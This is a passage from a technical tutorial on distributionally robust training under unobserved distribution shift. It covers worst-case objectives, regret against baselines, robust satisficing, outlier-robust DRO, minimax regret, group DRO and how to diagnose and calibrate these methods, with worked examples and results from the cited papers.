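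Real targets can contain shifts in both directions. Suppose two recorded groups each have a source recovery rate of 0.8. At the target, the rate falls to 0.7 in the group that makes up three quarters of patients and rises to 0.9 in the other. The average excess error is 0.010 with ordinary training, 0.0075 at a level of 1.25, 0.010 again at 1.5, and 0.030 at 2. The best level, 1.25, permits rates from 0.75 to 0.84, which includes neither group's actual rate. Covering both rates requires a level of 2, where the excess error is three times that of ordinary training.

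### The limit of extreme pessimism

At a level of 2, the model predicts exactly 50% for every patient with a source probability between 25% and 75%. At a level of 10, that range widens to 5% to 95%.

For numerical outcomes and squared error, predictions approach the midpoint between the lowest and highest outcomes possible for the given inputs as the objective grows more pessimistic. This is because the worst-case target distribution comes to put nearly all its weight on the outcome furthest from the prediction, and the midpoint minimises that distance. If any patient might stay in hospital from zero to ten days, every prediction tends towards five, even if nearly all source patients went home after two. In this limit, the inputs affect the prediction only if they change the range of possible outcomes.

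### Falling back on a baseline

A constant prediction is rarely a useful thing to fall back on. Research on treatment decisions has an alternative, which is to measure the worst case relative to current practice. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, learn rules for whom to treat from records in which unrecorded traits may have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They choose the policy π that solves

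$$\min_\pi\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}(\Gamma)}\;\big\{V_w(\pi)-V_w(\pi_0)\big\},$$

where V is the average loss, π₀ is a baseline policy such as treating nobody, and w is a set of weights on past patients. The difference in braces is the regret, and a negative regret means an improvement on the baseline.

Without hidden confounding, the right weight for a patient is w̃, which is 1 divided by the probability that someone with the same recorded traits gets the treatment that patient got. Tan's odds limit allows the true weight to lie anywhere in the range

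$$1+\Gamma^{-1}(\tilde w-1)\;\le\; w\;\le\; 1+\Gamma(\tilde w-1).$$

If a quarter of similar patients got the treatment, w̃ is 4, and a level of 2 allows weights from 2.5 to 7.

The baseline has zero regret against itself, so the lowest worst-case regret can't be positive as long as the baseline is among the policies considered. Kallus and Zhou prove that if the true weights lie within the limits, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. As the level of pessimism rises, fewer departures from the baseline look safe, and eventually the method recommends keeping the baseline.

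Kallus and Zhou's main test used the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in both an observational study and a randomised trial. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the researchers stopped that arm early. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment. They varied the bonus to make the therapy look better or worse overall.

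When the therapy was bad for nearly everyone, the cautious policy avoided the harm that ordinary policy learning caused, but it could not improve on the baseline of treating nobody. With an intermediate bonus, it improved on the baseline at moderate levels of pessimism, while ordinary methods still did harm. When the therapy was good for nearly everyone, the cautious policy did worse than the ordinary one because it kept defaulting to no treatment. Staying safe relative to the baseline meant missing some benefits, and how much was missed depended on how good the baseline was.

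Kallus and Zhou also suggest training a policy at each of several assumed levels of confounding and plotting its worst-case regret at all the others. In the hormone data, a policy trained at 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true confounding was between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained at 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and seemed to lose little if the confounding was weaker. But the plot compares only worst cases, so it can't show how much the extra caution worsens performance on the actual target.

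Some excess caution comes from using a loose bound. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that Kallus and Zhou's bound is looser than the odds limit requires, which makes the policies too conservative. They derive the tightest possible bounds. In simulations in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), a tighter bound did better than Kallus and Zhou's as confounding grew.

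Jin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of worst case, which can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that hidden confounding leaves a worker's expected earnings somewhere between $5,000 and $9,000 with job training, and between $3,000 and $6,000 without it. If the aim is the highest guaranteed earnings, the worker gets training, because it guarantees $5,000 rather than $3,000. If the aim is a guaranteed improvement on no training, the worker gets no training, because training could reduce expected earnings by $1,000. Under a rule by Pu and Zhang, the worker would get training, because the largest possible gain of $6,000 exceeds the largest possible loss.

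The same device works for predictions. In the recovery example, let b be the prediction of an existing model, and subtract its loss from the new model's before taking the worst case. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\max_q\;\big\{(c-q)^2-(b-q)^2\big\},$$

and the best cautious prediction is the permitted recovery rate closest to b instead of the one closest to 50%. If the existing model predicts 0.9, the cautious prediction rises from 0.8 to 0.9 as the level goes from 1 to 2, and then stays there. This removes all the excess error if the target rate is 0.9 but quadruples it if the rate is 0.7. The baseline therefore needs to reflect real knowledge about the target. Using the ordinary model as the baseline achieves nothing, because the source is always a permitted target and no other model beats the ordinary one there. The method would return the ordinary model at every level.

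### A bound with a best radius

The recovery example has only one input group and one outcome, but *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, by Li, Mao, Xu and Zhan, gives a general result for Wasserstein balls. It bounds the excess error on the actual target, which is the model's target error minus the lowest target error any model in its class could achieve. Earlier theory either assumed no shift or bounded the worst-case risk itself, so a larger radius could only make the bound worse.

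They assume that losses lie between 0 and M, that the data occupy a bounded region of diameter D, and that moving a data point by one unit changes its loss by at most L. Let B(r) be the ball of radius r around the source, W the Wasserstein distance, and J_P and J_Q the lowest achievable errors on the source and target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error of the model trained at radius r is at most

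$$L\min_{P'\in B(r)}W(P',Q)+\Lambda_r+(J_P-J_Q)+\frac{48\,\mathcal{C}+72LD}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The term containing the minimum is the uncovered shift, the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball. It falls as the radius grows, and is zero once the ball contains the target. Λ_r is the price of caution:

$$\Lambda_r=\max_{P'\in B(r)}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\ell(f_P(X),Y)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f_P(X),Y)],$$

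where f_P is the best model for the source. This penalty is zero at a radius of zero and never falls as the radius grows. The other terms don't depend on the radius. They consist of the difference in difficulty between the source and target, and a sampling error that depends on the sample size n and on 𝒞, a measure of how flexible the class of models is.

If s is the true distance between source and target, the uncovered shift adds L(s − r) to the bound at any radius r up to s. Raising the radius by a small amount h lowers this term by Lh. The penalty rises by at most Lh, because every distribution in the larger ball is within h of one in the smaller ball. The bound therefore can't rise before the radius reaches s. Beyond s there is no uncovered shift, so the bound can only stay level or rise. It is smallest at r = s, though smaller radii may do equally well.

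At the best radius, the shift-related part of the bound is Λ_s, compared with Ls for ordinary training, so the potential improvement is Ls − Λ_s. This is zero if the ordinary model's worst-case loss already grows at the full rate L, and the bound then gives no reason to prefer worst-case training at any radius.

### When the bound moves and the decision doesn't

A trade-off in an upper bound doesn't prove that the error has one. Li and colleagues' own illustration makes this clear. The decision is a number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − θz|, and every source data point has z = 1. Ordinary training chooses θ = 1, which has no loss on the source. At radius r, the worst-case risk is

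$$1-\theta+\theta r=1-\theta(1-r).$$

For any radius below 1, the minimum is still at θ = 1. Above 1, it jumps to θ = 0, where the loss is 1 for every z.

Suppose every target point has z = 1.5. The true shift is then 0.5, and the ideal decision, θ = 2/3, has zero loss. All source points are identical, so there is no sampling error.

| Radius | Decision θ | Bound on excess error | Actual excess error |
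|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Between radii of 0.5 and 1 the bound doubles, but the decision and the actual error stay the same. Setting the radius to the true shift gives the same decision as ordinary training. The error never falls, and it changes only in a single jump, when it doubles. With every target point at z = 3, the same jump would halve the error, from 2 to 1, and no larger radius would undo the improvement. The error curve can therefore be flat, or have a step in either direction, without the U-shape that the theorem might suggest.

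### Robust satisficing

Li and colleagues compare worst-case training with robust satisficing, a method that Long and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its user doesn't choose a set of plausible targets. Instead, they choose an acceptable loss τ, and the method finds the model whose loss exceeds τ by the smallest possible multiple of the distance from the source data:

$$\min_{f,\;k\ge 0} k\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{P'}[\ell(f(X),Y)]\le\tau+k\,W(P',\hat P)\quad\text{for every }P',$$

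where P̂ is the training sample. The smallest k is the model's fragility. Since the condition also applies to the training sample itself, τ can't be below the lowest achievable training loss. The amount ε by which τ exceeds that minimum is the method's measure of pessimism. A larger ε allows a worse fit to the source in return for a lower fragility.

The bound on excess target error has the same structure as before. The shift-related part is now

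$$k\,s+\varepsilon .$$

A larger radius in worst-case training shortens the uncovered distance, while a larger ε in robust satisficing reduces k, the damage per unit of distance. Some of the shift therefore always counts against robust satisficing unless k is zero, but its user doesn't have to specify which target distributions are possible.

In the one-point example, robust satisficing chooses θ = 1 − ε, with a fragility of 1 − ε, so its decision changes smoothly. If the target is at 1.5, its excess error falls from 0.5 at ε = 0 to 0.2 at ε = 0.2 and zero at ε = 1/3, then rises to 0.4 at ε = 0.6. However, the method's bound is 0.5 + 0.5ε, which rises from the start, so an analyst who minimised it would choose ordinary training and miss the improvement.

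If the target is at 0.5 instead, the shift is the same size, but every increase in ε increases the error. Reducing θ helps when z is too high and hurts when z is too low, as lower predictions did in the recovery example.

### Using the size or direction of the shift

Li and colleagues propose rules for setting both methods when the analyst knows something about the shift. If its size s is known but its direction is not, they set the radius of worst-case training to s, and τ in robust satisficing to the worst loss the ordinary model could have within that radius. The two methods then have nearly equal penalties, but worst-case training has no uncovered shift, while robust satisficing still has the ks term. The bound for worst-case training is therefore lower by ks, apart from sampling error.

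If the direction of the shift is known but its size is not, the radius is the distance to a nominal target along that direction, as described earlier, and τ is the ordinary model's loss at that target. In this case, the penalty for robust satisficing is no larger than for worst-case training, again apart from sampling error, because the ball also includes shifts in other directions.

Robust satisficing has the smaller bound overall if the nominal shift is short enough relative to the true one:

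$$\frac{\text{nominal distance}}{\text{true distance}}\le 1-\frac{k}{L}.$$

If k is half of L, for example, this holds when the analyst assumes at most half the true shift. When the assumed shift is at least as large as the true one, worst-case training leaves no shift uncovered but has a larger penalty, so the bounds don't settle which method is better. If the known direction is the worst one, worst-case training has the advantage unless the analyst greatly underestimates the shift. Li and colleagues warn against enlarging the radius to exploit this, since real shifts often don't follow the worst direction.

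These comparisons are between upper bounds, which did not track the actual errors well in the one-point example. The simulations are more direct evidence. In them, a shop orders two products before it knows demand. Source demand for each product is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two demands have a correlation of 0.3. Each unsold unit costs 1. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2, and the shop can order at most 105 units in total.

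For this loss, training against an unrestricted Wasserstein ball of any radius gives the same decision as ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore limited the ball to normal distributions with the original variances and correlation but different means. Their experiment is evidence about this restricted method but provides little evidence about the usual one.

The known-size experiment used 500 random directions for each size of shift. Worst-case training had lower target losses than robust satisficing overall, as the comparison of bounds suggested. Robust satisficing did worse than ordinary training, and the gap widened as the shift grew. Worst-case training didn't beat ordinary training in every direction. It led to larger orders of product 2, whose shortages are more expensive, which helped when demand for product 2 rose but could hurt when demand for product 1 rose.

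The costs explain why moderate caution can help here and more caution can do harm. With the true source means, ordinary training leads to orders of about 51.3 units of product 1 and 51.9 of product 2. That leaves room for fewer than two more units, so any substantial increase in product 2 must come out of product 1. If demand for one product rises far beyond the available stock and demand for the other doesn't change, the first small transfer from product 1 to product 2 gains about 5 per unit when the rise is in product 2 and loses about 3 when it is in product 1. After several units, a further transfer gains only about 2 per unit in the first case, because product 1 is now clearly short, and loses about 4 in the second, because product 2 is now clearly overstocked.

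In the known-direction experiment, the true shift was 16 and the nominal shifts ranged from a third of that to four times that. Li and colleagues drew 50 directions in which demand rose mainly for product 1 and 50 in which it rose mainly for product 2.

| Nominal shift | Demand rises mainly for product 1 | Demand rises mainly for product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Much too small | Worst-case training stays close to ordinary training and can be slightly better | Both methods can beat ordinary training, and robust satisficing can be the better of the two |
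| Too large | Robust satisficing deteriorates rapidly | Worst-case training does better than robust satisficing |
| Far too large | Worst-case training also gets increasingly worse | Worst-case training loses some of its advantage |

Worst-case training still protected product 2, even though we knew that demand would rise for product 1. If the direction of the shift is known, building it into the uncertainty set would make better use of that information than using it only to choose the radius.

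In Li and colleagues' other application, ten stores order stock in advance, then move goods between themselves or place emergency orders once they know the demand. Average demand is 20 per store at the source and higher at the target. The true shift has a total length of 4, which is only about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly. Emergency orders cost 30 per unit, and the researchers tried prices of 5, 10 and 20 for advance orders.

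When the nominal shift was too small, both methods generally cost less than ordinary training, and robust satisficing cost the least when the underestimate was large. When the nominal shift was too large, the result depended on the advance price. At a price of 5, worst-case training quickly led to so much stock that emergency and transport costs were close to zero. Further pessimism only added unneeded inventory, so the method ended up costing substantially more than ordinary training. At a price of 20, its orders were more restrained, and it could beat robust satisficing, whose orders kept rising steadily with the nominal shift.

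## Other ways worst-case training fails, and the signs of each

Lowering the sensitivity level helps only if the model is too pessimistic. Worst-case training can also produce the same model as ordinary training, whatever the level, or focus on mislabeled examples. If the estimates behind the bound are poor, the bound is wrong at every level.

### Classifiers that match ordinary training

In the two-product ordering problem, training against an unrestricted Wasserstein ball gave the same decision as ordinary training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for classification with f-divergence balls.

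Their first theorem is about error rates, so a wrong classification costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Let R be a classifier's error rate on the source, and R_adv its worst-case error rate over a ball that limits inputs and labels jointly. For any two classifiers f₁ and f₂ with R_adv(f₁) < 1,

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f_1)<R_{\text{adv}}(f_2)\iff R(f_1)<R(f_2).$$

Ranking classifiers by their worst-case error rate over the ball gives the same order as ranking them by their error rate on the source distribution, until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. This also holds when the rates are estimated from a finite sample.

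This happens because the loss has only two values. The worst target gives more weight to misclassified examples and less to the rest, and how far it can go depends only on how many misclassified examples there are. For the χ² divergence with radius δ, the worst-case rate is

$$R_{\text{adv}}=R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a radius of 0.5, an error rate of 0.1 becomes 0.31 and an error rate of 0.2 becomes 0.48. The better classifier is still the better one. (Hu and colleagues leave out the ½ in the earlier definition of this divergence, so their 0.5 is a radius of 0.25 there.)

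Real training replaces the error rate with a smooth loss such as log loss. The second theorem covers such losses, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. For the usual classification losses and a differentiable f, worst-case training then yields the classifier with the lowest error on the source. A third theorem covers limited models and finite data. In that setting, any solution of the worst-case problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors. (Strictly, "solution" here means a stationary point, which is a true minimum for a linear model with a convex loss.) Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

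The first theorem doesn't apply when errors have different costs. Suppose a missed case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. One classifier misses a case for 2% of patients and raises no false alarms, so its average cost is 0.20. Another misses no cases but raises false alarms for 25% of patients, so its average cost is 0.25. At the same radius of 0.5, their worst-case costs are 1.19 and 0.56, so the second classifier ranks better in the worst case despite its higher average cost.

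Predicted probabilities can also change when classifications don't. For example, RU regression never moves a flexible model's probabilities across 50%, so decisions with a 50% cut-off stay the same, but a hospital that acts at a risk of 15% may make different decisions. It is therefore worth comparing decisions at several levels of pessimism, using the cut-off and the consequences of errors that will apply in deployment.

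As a remedy, Hu and colleagues restrict the shift to changes in the proportions of groups that the analyst defines. Every example in a group gets the same weight, so the worst target can't single out the misclassified ones. For the χ² divergence and a small radius, the worst-case error rate becomes

$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

where p(z) is the share of group z and R_z its error rate. Consider a classifier with an error rate of 5% in a group that makes up nine tenths of the data and 55% in the rest. Its overall rate is 10%, but its worst-case rate at a radius of 0.5 is about 21%. A classifier with a 12% error rate in both groups has a worst-case rate of 12%, so this objective prefers it.

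Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with groups defined by the class labels. Compared with ordinary training, the unrestricted ball gave a higher source error on all eight. The grouped method reduced the worst-case error on seven and made no difference on the eighth. On an income dataset, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the source error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The source error rose more on a blood-donor dataset, from 22.4% to 33.4%, while the worst-case error fell from 62.3% to 36.7%.

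These tests measured performance under the kind of shift that the training assumed, not under a naturally occurring one. The remedy also needs a group label for every training example, and by definition those labels are unavailable when the shift is unobserved. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples by when or where they were collected. This might work if the hidden trait varies between those groups, but it can't protect against a change in the trait within every group.

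### Wrong labels

Mislabelled examples tend to have large losses, so worst-case training gives them extra weight. If 5% of the labels for some kind of input are wrong and a model gets the others right, the mislabelled examples make up 20% of the worst target under the selection-bias limit at a level of 4, and 80% at a level of 16. Lowering the level reduces their share but also removes protection against the real shift.

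Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that DRO performed poorly and unstably on real datasets, and traced part of the problem to outliers. When they removed suspected outliers from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, DRO became more accurate and more stable. It got worse again when they flipped some of the remaining labels. Large swings in accuracy during training are one sign that outliers are affecting DRO.

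The DORO method assumes that at most a share ε of the training data are outliers. At each training step, it discards the share ε of the batch with the highest losses and computes the worst-case loss on the rest. Suppose a batch of 100 has 5 mislabelled examples with a loss of 10, 15 hard but correct ones with a loss of 2, and 80 easy ones with a loss of 0.5. The average loss of the worst 20% is 4.0, and more than half of it comes from the mislabelled examples. With ε set to 5%, DORO drops those 5 examples, and the average of the worst 20% of the remainder is about 1.7, nearly all of it from the hard examples. With ε at 20%, it would drop the hard examples as well.

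Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved accuracy and stability compared with plain DRO, but the analyst has to choose ε, and their model selection used group labels in the validation data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no formal convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. With 10,000 independent variables of unit variance, for example, nearly every clean point lies about 100 units from the mean. If 1% of the data are outliers at the same distance but all in the same direction, their losses look normal, so they can pass the filter and move the estimated mean by about one unit.

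Under hidden shift, losses alone aren't enough to distinguish mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones that are hard to predict. A frail patient whose frailty nobody recorded looks like a robust patient with a surprising outcome, and so does a robust patient with a wrong label. If possible, someone should check the original records of the examples with the largest weights before a filter discards them. Correcting the labels is safer than choosing ε because it keeps the frail patients in the data.

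### Noise that no model could avoid

Correctly labelled data can cause a similar problem if some possible targets are harder to predict than others. The worst-case objective then concentrates on the hardest target, even if no model could do much better there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising regret instead:

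$$\min_f\;\max_{Q'\in\mathcal U}\Big\{\mathbb E_{Q'}[\ell(f)]-\min_{f'}\mathbb E_{Q'}[\ell(f')]\Big\}.$$

Kallus and Zhou measured regret against one fixed baseline. Here the baseline is the best available model for each target, so regret excludes the loss no model could avoid.

In Agarwal and Zhang's example, every outcome at target 1 is 0.1, while outcomes at target 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only possible predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

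| Prediction | Loss at target 1 | Loss at target 2 | Regret at target 1 | Regret at target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Worst-case training selects 0.6, which lowers the largest loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But most of the loss at target 2 is noise, and choosing 0.6 greatly increases the error at target 1. Minimax regret selects 0.3, which lowers the largest regret from 0.21 to 0.03.

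Noise also pulled the worst-case predictions towards 50% in the recovery example. Minimising regret means limiting (c − q)², the squared gap between the predicted and true recovery rates, and the best prediction is then the midpoint of the permitted rates. At a level of 2 these run from 0.6 to 0.9, so the prediction is 0.75 instead of 0.6. The excess error falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 if the true rate is 0.7, and from 0.09 to 0.0225 if it is 0.9. Ordinary training has an excess error of 0.01 in both cases, so minimising regret still does worse than ordinary training when the rate rises to 0.9.

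Minimax regret is most useful when the possible targets differ in noise and one model can do nearly as well as the best model on each. It can choose poorly when the best models for the targets differ greatly. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two targets and three models. With their small constant set to 0.01, model A has losses of 0.50 and 0.90, model B has 0.51 and 0.40, and model C has 0 and 1. Minimax regret picks A, whose largest regret is 0.50, compared with 0.51 for B. Worst-case training picks B, which seems better because its loss is only 0.01 higher than A's on the first target and 0.50 lower on the second.

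Subtracting the unavoidable loss does not solve the problem of wrong labels. If a permitted target contains mostly mislabelled examples, the best model for that target predicts the wrong labels, so a correct model has large regret.

Training against regret also takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm works with a finite list of targets, each defined by a set of weights on the training data. It first trains the best model for each target. It then repeatedly trains a model on a mixture of the targets, giving more weight to those with high regret. The final predictor is a random choice among the models from all the rounds. To keep the optimisation error below the sampling error, they suggest n² rounds for n examples, which is 100 million rounds for 10,000 examples. About n rounds would be enough to match their slower rate of convergence, but this is still impractical for a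 large network. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops faster methods for the same kind of objective.

Regret can be easier to estimate than worst-case risk. For squared error and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang show that sampling error can shrink as 1/n for regret but may shrink only as 1/√n for worst-case risk. Regret subtracts one model's loss from another's, which cancels noise that affects both.

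To check whether noise is the problem, the analyst can train a separate model on the kinds of input that get the most weight. If its loss on new examples of those kinds is hardly lower than the original model's, there was little to gain by concentrating on them. This check can mislead if the separate model has too few examples to learn from.

### Networks that fit every training example

A large neural network can fit all its training data almost perfectly. Every training loss is then close to zero, and so is any weighted average of them. The network is already nearly optimal for both ordinary and worst-case training, at every level of pessimism, so the worst-case objective has nothing left to improve. This can look like the classification problem that Hu and colleagues describe, but near-zero training losses distinguish it.

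*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied this with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among known groups. The first of its three tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The second was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few blond people were men. The third was to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, when words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

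The table gives test accuracy in the worst group. The strong penalty is a much larger ridge penalty than usual, and early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data.

| Task | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
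| Hair colour | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect in every group, so the failures came from poor generalisation in the small ones. Stronger regularisation stops the network from fitting everything, so a better fit on some groups means a worse fit on others, and the objective determines which groups fit worse. Ordinary training did worse on the birds with stronger regularisation because it fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one.

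Regularisation doesn't help all groups equally. With the strong penalty, the smallest bird group still had a 15.4-percentage-point gap between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on the bird data from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high favoured the small groups and hurt performance on the large ones.

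The comparison with ordinary training also overstates what the worst-case objective contributes, because group DRO uses group labels and ordinary training doesn't. Sampling every group equally often, which uses the same labels, achieved 88.0% on the birds and 83.3% on hair colour after tuning, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The difference was large only on sentence pairs, where equal sampling achieved 64.8% and group DRO achieved 77.7%.

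With unobserved shift there are no such group labels, but the analyst can detect this failure without them. If the worst-case loss is near zero on the training data and much higher on held-out source data, the network has overfitted. The analyst can then increase the penalty or stop training earlier, guided by the held-out worst-case loss at the chosen level. The best kind of regularisation varies. For the language model in the third task, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

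Overfitting can also hurt models that don't fit every example. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, derive a bound on the excess worst-case risk of f-divergence training. The bound shrinks more slowly for some divergences than for others. For the χ² divergence, it shrinks as one over the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In their simulations with linear classifiers, a ridge penalty reduced the worst-case loss on new data.

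### Benchmarks on naturally occurring shifts

Most of the results so far come from shifts that researchers built into the data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on naturally occurring shifts in tabular data. The 2025 revision, since published in *Management Science*, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of source and target distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

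A mismatch between the benchmark and hidden shift doesn't seem to explain this. Wang and colleagues found that the most common shifts in their data were changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which is the kind of change unobserved variables produce. They also found that the type of model and the way of choosing its settings affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius. Consistent with this, Gardner found in *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* that standard models with low error on the source were also among the best under shift.

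These results make it hard to recommend worst-case training as a default for tabular data. They don't rule out gains where the analyst knows something specific about the shift, and Wang and colleagues argue for fitting the method to the shift. But a robust neural network that beats an ordinary one may still lose to well-tuned boosted decision trees, which are often a strong choice for tables. So anyone who reports a gain from worst-case training should compare it with more than one type of ordinary model, and tune those models with the same effort.

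### Errors in the density ratios and outcome models

If the estimated density ratios ŵ and loss predictions ĝ are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate inside the omitted-variable bound is off by

$$\mathbb E_P\big[(\hat w(X)-w(X))\,(g(X)-\hat g(X))\big],$$

even with unlimited data. The sensitivity parameter does not cover this error, because it describes only what the recorded inputs leave out.

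In the hospital example, the correct density ratios are 0.4 for younger patients and 1.6 for older ones, and the correct loss predictions are 0.10 and 0.30. Suppose an over-regularised classifier gives ratios of 0.7 and 1.3, and the loss model predicts 0.20 for everyone. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.23 instead of 0.26. With the correct k of 0.28, the bound is about 0.31, which is below the true target error of 0.34. Raising k to 0.37 would bring the bound up to 0.34, but it would treat an estimation error as hidden shift. In training, it would also make the model more cautious than the hidden shift justifies.

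Density ratios can be tested simply, because correct ratios make the weighted source match the target in every recorded variable. The ratios should average 1 over the source, and the weighted source average of each input should equal its target average. The faulty ratios above pass the first check, because 0.7 and 1.3 average to 1. They fail the second, because they make older patients 65% of the weighted source when the target has 80%. The analyst should also check squares and combinations of inputs, because the averages can match even when the distributions differ.

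Even accurate ratios can give a noisy bound. In Agarwal and Zhang's theory, the main part of the sampling error grows with the square root of the mean squared weight. That mean is 1.36 in the hospital example, so 1,360 source patients are about as informative as 1,000 target patients. If the target resembled only 1% of the source, the mean would be at least 100, and 10,000 source patients would be as informative as at most 100 target patients. Agarwal and Zhang also propose a version of minimax regret that divides each target's regret by a measure of how hard it is to estimate, so that targets with extreme weights don't dominate.

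When the ratios are wrong but overlap is good, the analyst can try to improve the estimates by using a more flexible classifier, and by fitting the ratios and loss predictions on different examples from those used to compute the bound. Capping extreme weights makes the estimate more stable but changes the population it describes. Where overlap is poor, the only real remedy is more data. If some target labels are available, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues can separate losses on inputs that were rare or absent in training from losses due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

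The same checks apply to RU regression with a linear model, which also relies on density ratios.

### Telling the failures apart

| Sign | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifications stay the same at every level, and training losses are well above zero | The ball preserves the source ranking of error rates | Compare decisions across levels, using the real cut-off and costs | Use real costs, or limit shifts to changes in recorded groups |
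| Models are alike at every level, and training losses are near zero | The network fits every training example | Compare worst-case loss on training and held-out source data | Stronger penalty or early stopping |
| Accuracy swings during training, and a few odd examples carry much of the weight | Wrong labels or other outliers | Check the original records, then retrain with the errors corrected | Correct the labels, or use DORO with a small ε |
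| Weight goes to inputs that every model predicts badly | Some targets are noisier than others | Train a separate model on those inputs | Minimax regret, if the list of targets is short |
| The weighted source doesn't match the target, or a few weights dominate | Poor density ratios or too little overlap | Compare weighted averages and compute the mean squared weight | Re-estimate the ratios, or collect data where overlap is poor |
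| The robust model beats its ordinary version but not other ordinary models | The type of model or its tuning matters more than the shift | Tune several ordinary models with equal effort | Improve the ordinary model first |
| Predictions crowd together as the level rises | The level may be too high | Compare the spread of predictions across levels | Lower the level, or measure losses against a good baseline |

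## Setting the level without labels from the target

An analyst can detect most of the failures above by testing on data they already have. The sensitivity level is harder to set because the source data don't depend on how strong the hidden shift will be. The usual method, tuning on held-out source data, favours little or no pessimism. If the analyst knows the size or direction of the shift, they can use that to set the level. Otherwise, they need something to compare the hidden shift with, most commonly the effect of a recorded variable.

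### Hiding a recorded variable

Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits*, called this benchmarking and tried it on a study of patients in critical care. The analyst pretends that a recorded variable is missing, measures how much its absence would matter, and uses the answer as a reference point for variables that really are missing. For the omitted-variable bound, the steps are:

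1. Choose a recorded variable or group of variables, and state how many times stronger than it the hidden variables could plausibly be.
2. Fit the loss model and the density ratios with every recorded input. These stand in for the long models.
3. Fit both again without the chosen variable, to get the short models.
4. Compute C_Y, C_D and ρ from the differences, multiply them together, and scale the product by the stated multiple. The result is the top of the plausible range for k.

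This procedure needs no target labels, because the stand-in long models use only source labels and target inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) uses much the same procedure to generalize an experiment's result to a new population. It re-estimates each person's weight without one variable and treats the change in the weights as the error from omitting that variable.

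In the hospital example, the only recorded input is age group, so that is the variable to hide.

| | Age hidden | Age included |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss, younger and older patients | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.30 |
| Density ratio, younger and older patients | 1 and 1 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| Unexplained variation in loss (σ²) | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared density ratio (ν²) | 1 | 1.36 |
| Estimated target error | 0.20 | 0.26 |

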